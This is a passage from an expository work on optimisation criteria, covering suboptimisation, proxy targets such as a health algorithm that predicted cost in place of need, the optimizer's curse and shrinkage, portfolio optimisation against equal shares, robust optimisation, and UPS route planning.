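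Watts describes a RAND study in which the analysts did find a suitable criterion. In 1951 the Air Force asked where to put overseas bases for its bombers, which looked like a routine question about terrain, climate and cost. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the work, realised that bases close to the Soviet Union would be easy for the Soviets to attack. His team eventually judged each arrangement largely by whether enough bombers would survive a surprise attack to strike back. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases only for refuelling. According to a later RAND account, this made the force more secure and saved a billion dollars in construction.

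To answer the narrow question well, the team had to ask what the bombers were for. Hitch (1960) generalised this point in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, arguing that analysts can often contribute nothing at a low level unless they also contribute at a higher one.

In 1956 Hitch hoped for a theory of how to choose criteria. Watts thinks there will never be a general method, since the criteria that mattered in the cases he examined, from the Battle of the Atlantic to the economic rise of the West, had little in common. He admits that he did not select the cases at random. His evidence rules out a single criterion for every problem, but a general method could still exist if it used the details of each case to choose different criteria, though nobody seems to have found one.

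### Suboptimisation

The criterion problem is harder in organisations because they divide decisions among many people. The head of a company cannot compare every delivery route, advertisement and machine setting with every other use of the money, so she divides the budget among departments and leaves the narrower choices to them. A department cannot work out how each of its choices affects the company's profit, so it adopts a criterion of its own and optimises that. This is *suboptimisation*, and McKean observed that all operations research involves it.

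He gave examples of criteria that can reduce a firm's profit: sales per dollar of selling expense, production cost per unit, and the number of rejected items per month. To illustrate the first, suppose a company sells goods in a nearby region and a remote one. Production costs 60 cents for each dollar of sales, which leaves 40 cents for selling expenses and profit.

| | Sales | Selling expense | Sales per dollar of expense | Profit |
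|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions | $1,400,000 | $130,000 | 10.8 | $430,000 |
| Nearby region only | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | 20.0 | $350,000 |

The sales department nearly doubles its ratio of sales to selling expense by abandoning the remote region, but this costs the company $80,000 a year. The remote region lowers the ratio because it brings in only $5 of sales per dollar of selling expense. Still, anything above $2.50 adds to profit, because $2.50 of sales leaves a dollar after production costs, enough to cover the dollar spent on selling. The department would have kept both regions if it had maximised 0.4 times its sales, minus its selling expense.

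Replacing ratios with differences doesn't remove every conflict, because a department also has to decide what to count. McKean's delivery department might compare its own costs and find that a fleet of trucks is cheapest. If the trucks take goods that used to fill railway wagons, another department may have to pay more to send part-loads. The trucks can also benefit other departments, for example by carrying advertisements. Economists make the same distinction between private and social costs when a factory burns soft coal and increases its neighbours' laundry bills.

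The cost of using equipment the firm already owns is also easy to get wrong. For a truck, it is whatever the truck would earn elsewhere, which may be its resale price or its value to another department. The price the firm once paid for it is irrelevant. A delivery department that treats idle trucks as free may take them from someone who needs them more.

### When the parts can be optimised separately

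Under some conditions, departments can each pursue their own criterion and still reach the best result for the firm. The central idea is to charge them a price for whatever they share. In *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*, a companion to Hitch's paper, Marshall (1953) proved a simple case of the theorem behind a "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources. He referred readers to the economist Kenneth Arrow for a more general version.

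Suppose two departments share a machine that is available for 45 hours a week. The first hour is worth $100 to the cutting department, and each further hour is worth $2 less than the one before. For the finishing department, the value starts at $70 and falls by $1 an hour. If machine time is free, cutting asks for 50 hours and finishing for 70, a total of 120. If the firm charges $50 an hour, each department stops when a further hour is no longer worth more than it costs, so cutting asks for 25 hours and finishing for 20, which together equal the 45 available.

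No other division of the 45 hours is worth more to the firm. Let V₁ and V₂ be the value that each department gets from its hours, p the price and R the total available. The departments choose x₁ and x₂ hours, which add up to R, and y₁ and y₂ are any other division that fits within R. Each department has chosen the hours that maximise its value minus its payment, so

V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) − pR ≥ V₁(y₁) + V₂(y₂) − p(y₁ + y₂) ≥ V₁(y₁) + V₂(y₂) − pR

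Adding pR to both ends shows that the departments' own choices are worth at least as much in total as the alternative. Each department needs to know the price but nothing about the other department.

The proof depends on several assumptions. The firm's gain must be the sum of the departments' gains, and one department's choice must not affect what the other's hours are worth. The departments must also measure their gains correctly. If finishing maximises the number of items it handles, it will buy hours to serve the wrong goal. Finally, there must be a price at which the requests add up to the supply. There may be no such price if a department needs 40 hours before it can produce anything, because its request then jumps from zero to 40 as the price falls.

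McKean discussed a real scheme of this kind, in which the US Defense Department had begun to charge military units for clothing, printing and sea transport that they might otherwise have received free. He thought it would work for clothing, because soldiers who paid for their uniforms out of an allowance would look after them. He expected their choices to fit the army's aims rather badly if they bought their rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance. A soldier who saves money on uniforms mostly bears the consequences himself, but saving on grenades also endangers the rest of his unit.

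Setting such prices requires a common measure, and Hitch thought analysts were too reluctant to use money. Many scientists in OR preferred physical measures, such as man-hours or tons of steel, even when these were inappropriate. Hitch agreed that money was irrelevant to some military problems, and he thought these included all of Koopman's examples. But where an operation used many kinds of resources, he considered money cost usually far better than the next best measure.

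### Whether partial improvements help

Real organisations rarely meet all these conditions, so there is no general guarantee that improving one part improves the whole. McKean made the same point, noting that analysts consider only some of the options, make only a few assumptions about outside events and use imperfect criteria. He thought some of the resulting optimisations might do worse than flipping coins.

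The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster formalised this worry in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An ideal allocation has to meet several conditions. They proved that if one of them cannot be met, the best attainable result generally requires departing from the others as well. Suppose a production department makes too many goods to keep its cost per unit low, and an overenthusiastic sales department spends too much selling them. If only the sales department adopts the rule that would suit a well-run firm, and sells only where the price covers the full cost of production and selling, the surplus stays in the warehouse. The theorem means that someone has to check how each partial improvement interacts with the remaining faults, but it doesn't imply that such improvements usually do harm.

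Hitch answered that analysts must break problems into smaller ones. They could reach "valid and useful conclusions" on these by choosing criteria consistent with the higher aims, and he denied that they should work only on higher-level versions of every problem. A convoy planner, for example, doesn't need a model of the whole war to know that supplies must cross the ocean. McKean (1957), in *Criteria of efficiency in government expenditures*, also thought this division was inevitable, and saw inconsistent criteria as its danger.

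This is a reasonable working rule, but the second-best theorem limits how far it can be relied on. Recognising the general features of the larger problem is often enough to reject a very bad criterion, such as the one that favours keeping ships in harbour. It may not be enough to choose between 5 and 10 escorts, because that choice depended on how many more crossings a sunk ship would have made.

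### Predicting cost in place of need

A health-care algorithm provides one of the best-documented modern examples of a wrong criterion. Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to decide whom to consider. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined one widely used product.

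The software calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance records for the previous year, excluding race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. The software's developers had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Cost seems a reasonable target, since sick people generally need expensive care and insurers already have the data.

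Obermeyer and his colleagues used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015 to compare the software's scores with patients' later costs and actual health. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the software predicted costs well, as intended. But the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure and diabetes control.

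This happened because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly due to poorer access to care. The software therefore understated Black patients' needs relative to White patients', which changed who got help. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until no more such swaps were possible, and the share rose to 46.5%.

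They then tested whether the fault lay in the label, the quantity a model is trained to predict. They trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and 26.7%, nearly double the first figure, when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

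The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that the company confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The company then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure. In 2021 Mullainathan and Obermeyer summed up the general fault in the title of another paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*.

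The number of chronic conditions is still only a proxy for what the hospital presumably wants, which is for its programme to improve people's health as much as possible. The sickest patients are not necessarily the ones it can help most. According to 2025 lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the key assumption behind such algorithms is that those with the greatest needs will benefit most.

Amy Finkelstein and colleagues tested a related assumption in *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020), a randomised trial of a well-known programme in Camden, New Jersey. The programme gave intensive support to patients with complex conditions who were often in hospital. The trial included 800 patients, and 62.3% of those offered the programme were back in hospital within six months, compared with 61.7% of those who were not. The programme may have helped patients in other ways, and other programmes may work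 better. To choose patients by how much they would benefit, a hospital would need to estimate what would happen to each of them with and without the programme, but its records show only one of these outcomes for each patient.

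## Picking the best of several uncertain estimates

If a hospital's estimates of each patient's benefit were right on average, but too high for some patients and too low for others, the patients with the highest estimates would still tend to benefit less than predicted. This is because an estimate that is too high is more likely to be among the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize's value.

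### Why unbiased estimates disappoint

An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors would average zero over many repetitions of the analysis. Let g(x) now be an unbiased estimate of the true value f(x) for every option x. As before, m is the option with the highest g and d is the one with the highest f. The disappointment is g(m) − f(m), the amount by which the chosen option is worth less than its estimate. Then

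g(m) − f(m) ≥ g(m) − f(d) ≥ g(d) − f(d)

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than d, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than m. The last term is the error in the estimate of d, which averages zero because d is the same option whatever the errors are. The average disappointment is therefore at least zero, and it is positive if the errors sometimes give another option a higher estimate than d. The error in the estimate of m need not average zero, because the errors help determine which option m is.

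Disappointment is different from the shortfall, f(d) − f(m). On average,

disappointment = shortfall + (g(m) − g(d))

The term in brackets is the chosen option's estimate minus the best option's estimate, and it is never negative. So the average shortfall is at most the average disappointment, and it may be much smaller. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of value, and that the decision itself may be perfectly good.

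### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options are each worth zero, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who chooses that option and trusts its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, even though no other choice would have been better. The expected disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. If that is $1 million, the expected disappointment is $850,000, whatever the options' common value.

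The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a diminishing rate. With two equally good options it is 0.56 standard deviations, with four it is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. For 30 options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a simulation error made their original figures for the disappointment much too low. They published the right figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). For Δ = 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as in the original paper. The old figures still appear in later work, such as Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The first three columns of the table below come from the correction,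 and the expected shortfall follows from the same assumptions.

| Gap between options (Δ) | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The shortfall is small at both ends of the table. When the options are nearly equal, mistakes are common but make little difference to the result. A mistake between options that are far apart loses much more, but it rarely happens.

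All these figures are for estimates with independent errors. In practice, estimates often share an assumption. Several plans for developing an oil field may all use the same guess about how much oil is there, and if the guess is too high, every plan looks too good. Shared errors make the average disappointment smaller, since they largely cancel out when the plans are compared. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always in the same direction, it is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero.

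Picking the highest estimate can do more damage when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first box is labelled 50, which is exactly right. The labels on the other nine are the true contents plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. Each of these nine boxes holds 45 coins, so choosing the highest label yields 15 fewer coins than expected and 5 fewer than the first box holds. The nine unreliable labels gave nine chances for a large overestimate to exceed the accurate label.

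### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with what the decision maker would have expected before the analysis. They call this "disciplined skepticism". Suppose that before seeing any estimates, she believes the true values of options of this kind follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. This is her *prior*. If an estimate g has a normal error with standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule gives a revised estimate of

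v = αg + (1 − α)μ, where α = s²/(s² + σ²)

The weight α is close to 1 if the estimate is precise and close to 0 if its error is large compared with the spread of the true values. The correction, known as *shrinkage*, therefore pulls each estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls unreliable ones further.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. Option A has an estimate of 10 with an error of 2, and option B has an estimate of 12 with an error of 6.

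| | Estimate | Error (σ) | Weight (α) | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 9/13 = 0.69 | 8.5 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 9/45 = 0.20 | 6.4 |

B has the higher estimate, but A is the better choice. If the two errors had been the same size, α would have been the same for both options, and the correction would have lowered both forecasts without changing their order.

If the prior and the error sizes are right, v is the average true value of all the options that would produce such an estimate. Picking the highest v then causes no disappointment on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds a short proof that picking the highest v is also at least as good, on average, as picking the highest g.

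Both conditions matter. In the example, A ranks ahead of B only if the prior standard deviation is below about 8.7. If it is 12, the revised estimates are 9.9 for A and 10.6 for B. If the prior standard deviation is 3 but B's error is 3 instead of 6, B's revised estimate rises to 8.5 and the two options are nearly equal. An analyst who doesn't know whether such projects usually differ by 3 or by 12 cannot settle the choice with this formula.

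Ben-Haim asks where these probability distributions are supposed to come from, and prefers to look for a decision that will still be acceptable if the estimates are badly wrong, which is the idea behind robust optimisation. Choosing a vague prior does not help, because as s grows, α approaches 1 and the correction disappears. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* observes that people's priors are generally vaguer than the truth, so some of the bias usually remains.

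Smith and Winkler suggest a *hierarchical* prior, which is based partly on the estimates themselves. If nine comparable projects have estimates near 5, they are some evidence about the tenth. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) develops this approach for collections of experiments. Its prior gives all the true effects a common scale but multiplies that scale by a separate factor for each experiment, so the amount of shrinkage can vary. The analyst still has to decide how widely those factors can range, and the data can help with that only if the experiments have enough in common.

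Shrinkage also corrects only for errors that the analyst has included in σ. The hospital software that predicted costs instead of health predicted those costs accurately, so correcting for prediction error would have changed little.

### Optimising over a sample

Many optimisation models contain a quantity that varies, such as daily demand. A common method is to take a sample of past or simulated days, calculate each decision's average performance over those days, and choose the decision with the best average. For a decision fixed in advance, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of its true average. But the highest of these averages is biased upwards, for the same reason as before.

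A bakery faces demand for 10 or 20 loaves a day with equal probability. A loaf costs $1 to make and sells for $3, and unsold loaves are worthless. Baking 10 always earns $20. Baking 20 earns $40 on a busy day and $10 on a quiet one, for an average of $25, which is the highest possible. The baker doesn't know the odds, so she estimates them from a sample of days. If her sample is a single busy day, she bakes 20 and expects $40. If it is a single quiet day, she bakes 10 and expects $20.

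| Days in sample | Average forecast | Average true profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $22.50 |
| 2 | $27.50 | $23.75 |
| 10 | $25.37 | $24.14 |

The average forecast is above $25 in every row, so the baker expects more than even a perfectly informed baker could earn. This happens because the baker picks the number of loaves that works best for the days in the sample, as if there were no other days. Larger samples reduce both the overestimate and the loss from choosing the wrong number of loaves.

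The bias remains after averaging over many decisions. Gelman describes a decision tree in which chance first determines the circumstances and someone then chooses between two options. If an analyst takes the higher estimated payoff in each set of circumstances and averages them, the result is too high because each of those estimates is too high on average. In a 2007 paper, Gelman and two colleagues used simulations to test two corrections, a hierarchical model and the parametric bootstrap. The bootstrap measures the bias by generating artificial data from a fitted model and repeating the analysis on them.

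A simpler remedy is to use separate data for the choice and the forecast. If the baker chooses with one set of days and estimates her profit with another, her forecast is unbiased, because the errors in the second set had no influence on her choice. However, she has less information to choose with. Machine-learning researchers do the same when they keep a test set apart from the data they use to train and select models. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out, the bias returns if someone compares several models on the test set and keeps the best one.

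The bias can also build up inside an algorithm. Q-learning, in which a program learns the value of actions by trial and error, updates each estimate using the highest estimated value among the next available actions, so any overestimate of that value passes into the new estimate. To counter this, Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, learned from different data, and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it.

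### Optimised portfolios against equal shares

Investment provides the best-known test of whether optimising with estimated data is worthwhile. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to choose a portfolio by weighing its expected return against its variance, a measure of risk. An investor maximises

expected return − (γ/2) × variance

where γ expresses how much she dislikes risk. The calculation needs an expected return for each asset, and a variance or covariance for each asset and pair of assets. Investors usually estimate them from past returns.

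Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method's main problem was its tendency to maximise the effects of errors in these inputs. A later publication by his firm, New Frontier Advisors' *Efficient Asset Management* (1998), described the problem as "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out". Michaud wrote in the 1989 paper that dividing the money equally could give better results, but he still rated optimisation above many ad hoc techniques.

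*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an extreme example. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead, the model's optimum is to put 635% of her money into the first asset and −535% into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. Because the two assets nearly always move together, this looks like a low-risk way to earn the one-point difference many times over. The modelled return is 14.4%, but the true expected return is still 8%, so the disappointment is 6.4 percentage points. The shortfall is the extra risk, as volatility rises from 20% to 26%.

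In the published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 portfolio models with equal shares on seven sets of monthly returns. The sets included US industries, national stock markets and groups of American shares sorted by company size and book value. In the main test, they estimated each model's inputs from the previous 120 months, recorded the resulting portfolio's return in the following month, then moved everything forward a month and repeated the process. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. The 2006 draft gives these monthly ratios for the basic Markowitz model:

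| Data | Optimum with hindsight | Optimum from the previous 120 months | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National markets | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares by size and book value, with four market factors | 0.54 | −0.003 | 0.18 |

Optimising with hindsight roughly doubles or triples the Sharpe ratio in two of the three sets, but optimising with only the information an investor would have had at the time does worse than equal shares in all three. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal shares on the Sharpe ratio, the amount of trading required, or the certainty-equivalent return, which is the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio.

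Several of the 14 models were designed to correct for estimation error. One shrank the estimated returns towards a common value, as in the formula for options A and B. In the 2006 draft it did only slightly better than the uncorrected model. It moved the estimates between 31% and 66% of the way to the common value, depending on the data, and the remaining errors still produced extreme portfolios. Ignoring expected returns worked better. A portfolio chosen only to minimise variance, without selling borrowed assets, had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares in four of the six data sets for which the draft reports results, though mostly by margins that could be due to chance.

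DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data optimisation needs. If the investor knows all the variances and covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns of N assets from M months of data, equal shares are the better choice on average when

S² − E² < N/M

where S is the true Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and E is that of equal shares. The left side measures what perfect optimisation would gain, and the right side measures what estimation error costs. With S = 0.2, E = 0.1 and 25 assets, the investor needs more than 833 months, or 69 years. When she also has to estimate the variances and covariances, the requirement grows. For figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues put it at around 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, which is 250 and 500 years. Investors commonly use five or ten.

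Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, replied that the inputs were at fault. Short samples of past returns often give implausible forecasts, such as a negative expected return on a risky asset, which no sensible investor would use. They reported that optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares when they took expected returns from longer samples or used other simple assumptions. In a 2025 restatement on the website of State Street, the financial company where Turkington works, they added that believing in equal shares implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless.

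The reply is right that a bad forecast is a poor test of an optimiser, and the success of portfolios that ignore expected returns supports it. But DeMiguel and colleagues used equal shares as a benchmark that any method should be able to beat, not as a recommendation. They also reported similar results when they used all the earlier data at each date instead of a fixed window, so a somewhat longer sample is not enough. In *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019) make the more conditional argument that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimising. A particular investor would still need to establish that she has that ability, and her past successes are subject to the same bias if they come from the best of several forecasting methods she has tried.

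Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Again no method beat equal weighting on every dataset and measure, though more methods than before beat it on some. After trading costs, the basic Markowitz model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for equal weighting on the American stocks sorted by size and book value, with the four factors added. On US industries, it had 0.06 against 0.22. With hindsight, the optimum had high ratios on both datasets, at 0.69 and 0.55.

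## Solutions that fail when the data or the constraints are slightly wrong

Errors in a model's constraints can make the model's optimum impossible to carry out. This can do more damage than a badly optimised portfolio, which earns an investor less than she expected but which she can still hold.

### Why optima press against constraints

An optimiser improves the objective until some constraint stops it, so the optimum usually meets several constraints with nothing to spare. These constraints are called *tight*. When a linear programme has its optimum at a corner, at least as many constraints are tight there as there are variables. Stigler's diet model has 77 variables, one for each food. At its optimum, 72 foods are at their lower limit of zero and five nutrients are exactly at their required minimum, which makes 77 tight constraints.

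The rule that food quantities can't be negative doesn't depend on measurements, but the nutrient requirements do. Suppose the cheapest diet is calculated to meet five of these requirements exactly, and the true amount of each nutrient is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below the calculated amount. If the five errors are independent, the diet has only a 1 in 32 chance of containing enough of all five nutrients. With ten requirements met exactly, the chance would be 1 in 1,024. A slightly more expensive diet with a few per cent to spare on each nutrient would almost certainly contain enough of them all.

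Errors that tend to go in the same direction improve these odds, and many violations are harmless, such as a diet with 0.01% too little vitamin C. The calculation shows that violations are likely, but it doesn't measure their size.

### A test on 90 linear programmes

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, used 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programmes, to measure how far solutions violate their constraints when the data are slightly wrong. They treated all coefficients of equality constraints as exact, along with simple fractions and numbers like 1, which probably express the structure of a problem. They treated the other coefficients as uncertain, since a number like −8.598819 looks like a measurement. They solved each problem as published, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by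 up to 0.01%, and checked whether the solution still met the constraints. In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of that constraint's right-hand side, the number that sets the limit.

A later survey by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), *Robust optimization*, examines one constraint from a problem called PILOT4, which requires a sum of positive and negative terms to be at least 23.387. The worst combination of 0.01% errors makes the solution miss this limit by about 105, or 450% of the limit. Such small errors can have this effect because large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. The absolute values of the terms must add up to more than a million, so errors of 0.01% can total more than 100, while the terms themselves sum to only about 23.

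How much a violation matters depends on what the constraint represents, so it can't be judged from the percentage alone. If the constraint balances the material flowing into and out of a plant, a deficit of 105 units on flows of a million may be easy to cover from stock. The same deficit could wreck a machine if the constraint is there to keep the machine within its safe load.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed new solutions that would withstand errors of 0.1%, ten times those in the test, and these never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

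### Robust optimisation

They found these solutions by *robust optimisation*, which requires a solution to meet the constraints for a whole range of possible data. The analyst first chooses an *uncertainty set*, U, containing all the values of the data that the solution should withstand. A constraint a·x ≤ b, with uncertain coefficients a, then becomes

a·x ≤ b for every a in U

This may be an infinite number of constraints, but they all hold if the worst one does, so the analyst can replace them with

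(the largest value of a·x for any a in U) ≤ b

For many kinds of set, this condition has an equivalent that a computer can handle about as easily as the original constraint. The simplest set lets each coefficient vary separately by up to δⱼ either side of its estimate aⱼ. The worst case has every coefficient at its most harmful value, which gives

Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b

Suppose a van can carry 1,000 kilograms, and each pallet weighs 50 kilograms according to its label but may be up to 5 kilograms heavier or lighter. With no margin for error, the van can take 20 pallets. To stay within its limit even if every pallet is at its heaviest, it can take only 18.

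It is unlikely that every pallet is 5 kilograms too heavy. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a *budget of uncertainty*, Γ (gamma), which limits how many coefficients can be at their worst at once. The constraint becomes

Σ aⱼxⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b

Setting Γ to zero gives the original constraint, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives the full worst case. The problem also stays linear, because the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|xⱼ| equals the minimum of Γz + Σpⱼ subject to z ≥ 0, pⱼ ≥ 0 and z + pⱼ ≥ δⱼ|xⱼ| for each j. The analyst only has to add some variables and linear constraints.

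With a budget of 10, the van takes 19 pallets, since 19 × 50 + 10 × 5 is exactly 1,000 kilograms. The table shows the chance of overloading the van if each pallet is equally likely to be 5 kilograms too heavy or 5 kilograms too light.

| Margin | Pallets | Overloaded, if errors are independent | Overloaded, if all errors are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 41% | 50% |
| Budget of 10 | 19 | 1% | 50% |
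| Full worst case | 18 | 0% | 0% |

If the errors are independent, giving up one pallet removes nearly all the risk. Bertsimas and Sim proved that, for n independent and symmetric errors within the stated ranges, the chance of violating the constraint is at most exp(−Γ²/2n), where Γ is the budget. A budget of 38 keeps that chance below one in a thousand with 100 uncertain coefficients, and a budget of 372 is enough with 10,000, because independent errors largely cancel out in a long sum.

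Another common choice is an ellipsoid, which makes the margin a multiple of the standard deviation of a·x. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compared it with separate ranges in the design of an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses how much to amplify each ring so that the antenna's response is between 0.9 and 1 for signals from a narrow range of directions and as small as possible for signals from elsewhere. Since no engineer can set an amplifier exactly, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas with small random errors in the amplification. The table gives the strongest unwanted response.

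| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust, separate ranges | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

The optimal design performs best in the model but is useless as an antenna because, as in PILOT4, it relies on very large terms that nearly cancel. The ellipsoid design has more than three times the unwanted response in the model, but its performance barely changes when the amplifiers are slightly inaccurate.

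*Distributionally robust optimisation* applies the same idea to probabilities. The analyst chooses a set of probability distributions, often all those within some distance of the observed data, and picks the decision with the best expected result under the least favourable of them. Suppose the baker who must choose between 10 and 20 loaves has seen four busy days out of ten. If she assumes the true frequency is 40%, baking 20 earns an average of $22 a day, against $20 for baking 10. If she allows for any frequency between 20% and 60%, baking 20 could average as little as $16, so she bakes 10. If half of all days are in fact busy, baking 20 would have averaged $25, and her caution costs her $5 a day.

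### The uncertainty set is also a model

Someone has to choose the uncertainty set, and this choice can be wrong in the same ways as the rest of the model. The last column of the pallet table shows what happens if a faulty scale at the depot makes every label wrong by the same amount. A budget of 10 gives no protection if every pallet is 5 kilograms heavier than its label, and 19 pallets overload the van if each is just 2.7 kilograms heavier. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet give a similar bound for a set that combines separate ranges with an ellipsoid, and this bound also assumes that the errors are independent, bounded and zero on average. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski listed choosing a reasonable set as one of the two major challenges of their method. They recommended ellipsoids only where there are strong reasons to believe that errors are random and that very large ones are rare.

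The usual reply is that an analyst can be fairly wrong about the set of possible errors and still do much better than by assuming no error. The antenna example supports this, since both robust designs were made for errors of 0.1% and coped with errors 20 times as large. A robust design can also make up for something missing from the original model. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a frame of bars, fixed at one end, to be as stiff as possible under one particular load. A stray force one-hundredth the size of that load, applied elsewhere, produced 17 times as much compliance, a measure of how much the frame gives way. They then designed a second frame to allow for stray forces up to a tenth of the main load, and its compliance under the main load was only 0.2% higher.

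Modellers can protect a design against stray forces only if they think of those forces first. An uncertainty set protects against errors in the constraints that someone has written down, but not against a missing constraint, such as the limit on salt that Dantzig's diet model at first lacked. In many organisations, the people who do the work know of constraints that nobody has written down.

### The first UPS routes

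The delivery company UPS ran into many such constraints when it began to optimise its drivers' routes. A typical driver in the United States makes 140 to 160 stops a day. Finding the cheapest order for these stops is a version of the *travelling salesman problem* in which some packages must also arrive within set times. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), a paper by UPS staff, describes how the company developed its system, ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation).

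Exact methods were too slow for planning UPS's delivery routes, because drivers leave as soon as their vans are full and one idle minute per driver per day would cost the company $15 million a year. The team instead wrote a fast program that improves a route step by step. Its routes saved money in laboratory tests. The team then optimised the stops from real routes and drove the resulting routes in a car. After several months of testing and improvement, they concluded that drivers would not be able to use the routes. UPS halted the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or close the project.

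Some of the trouble was in the data, as the maps put customers in the wrong places and gave wrong travel times. But the routes also broke rules that the model did not contain:

- Drivers were used to a regular pattern, which let them avoid, for example, passing a school as the children came out. The computed routes changed from day to day.
- Workers loaded each van roughly in the usual order of delivery. A driver who followed a different order had to search for packages at each stop.
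- Businesses expected deliveries early and a collection at the end of the day. The program sometimes scheduled their deliveries for the time of the collection.

UPS had been delivering packages for about a century but had few written rules for what made a good route. The team spent months building routes by hand, at first for a single route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, to find out. They eventually decided to use the *base route*, a fixed path through every street in an area that UPS engineers had drawn up for planning and loading. From past deliveries they worked out the usual range of positions for each customer, such as third to tenth on the route. If a customer's range is L to U and the new route puts the customer in position D, the program adds a penalty of

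c₁ × max(0, L − D) + c₂ × max(0, D − U)

to the cost of the route, where c₁ and c₂ are the penalties per position for arriving too early or too late in the order. A route can therefore depart from custom when the saving is large enough. The team also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, which increase the risk of accidents.

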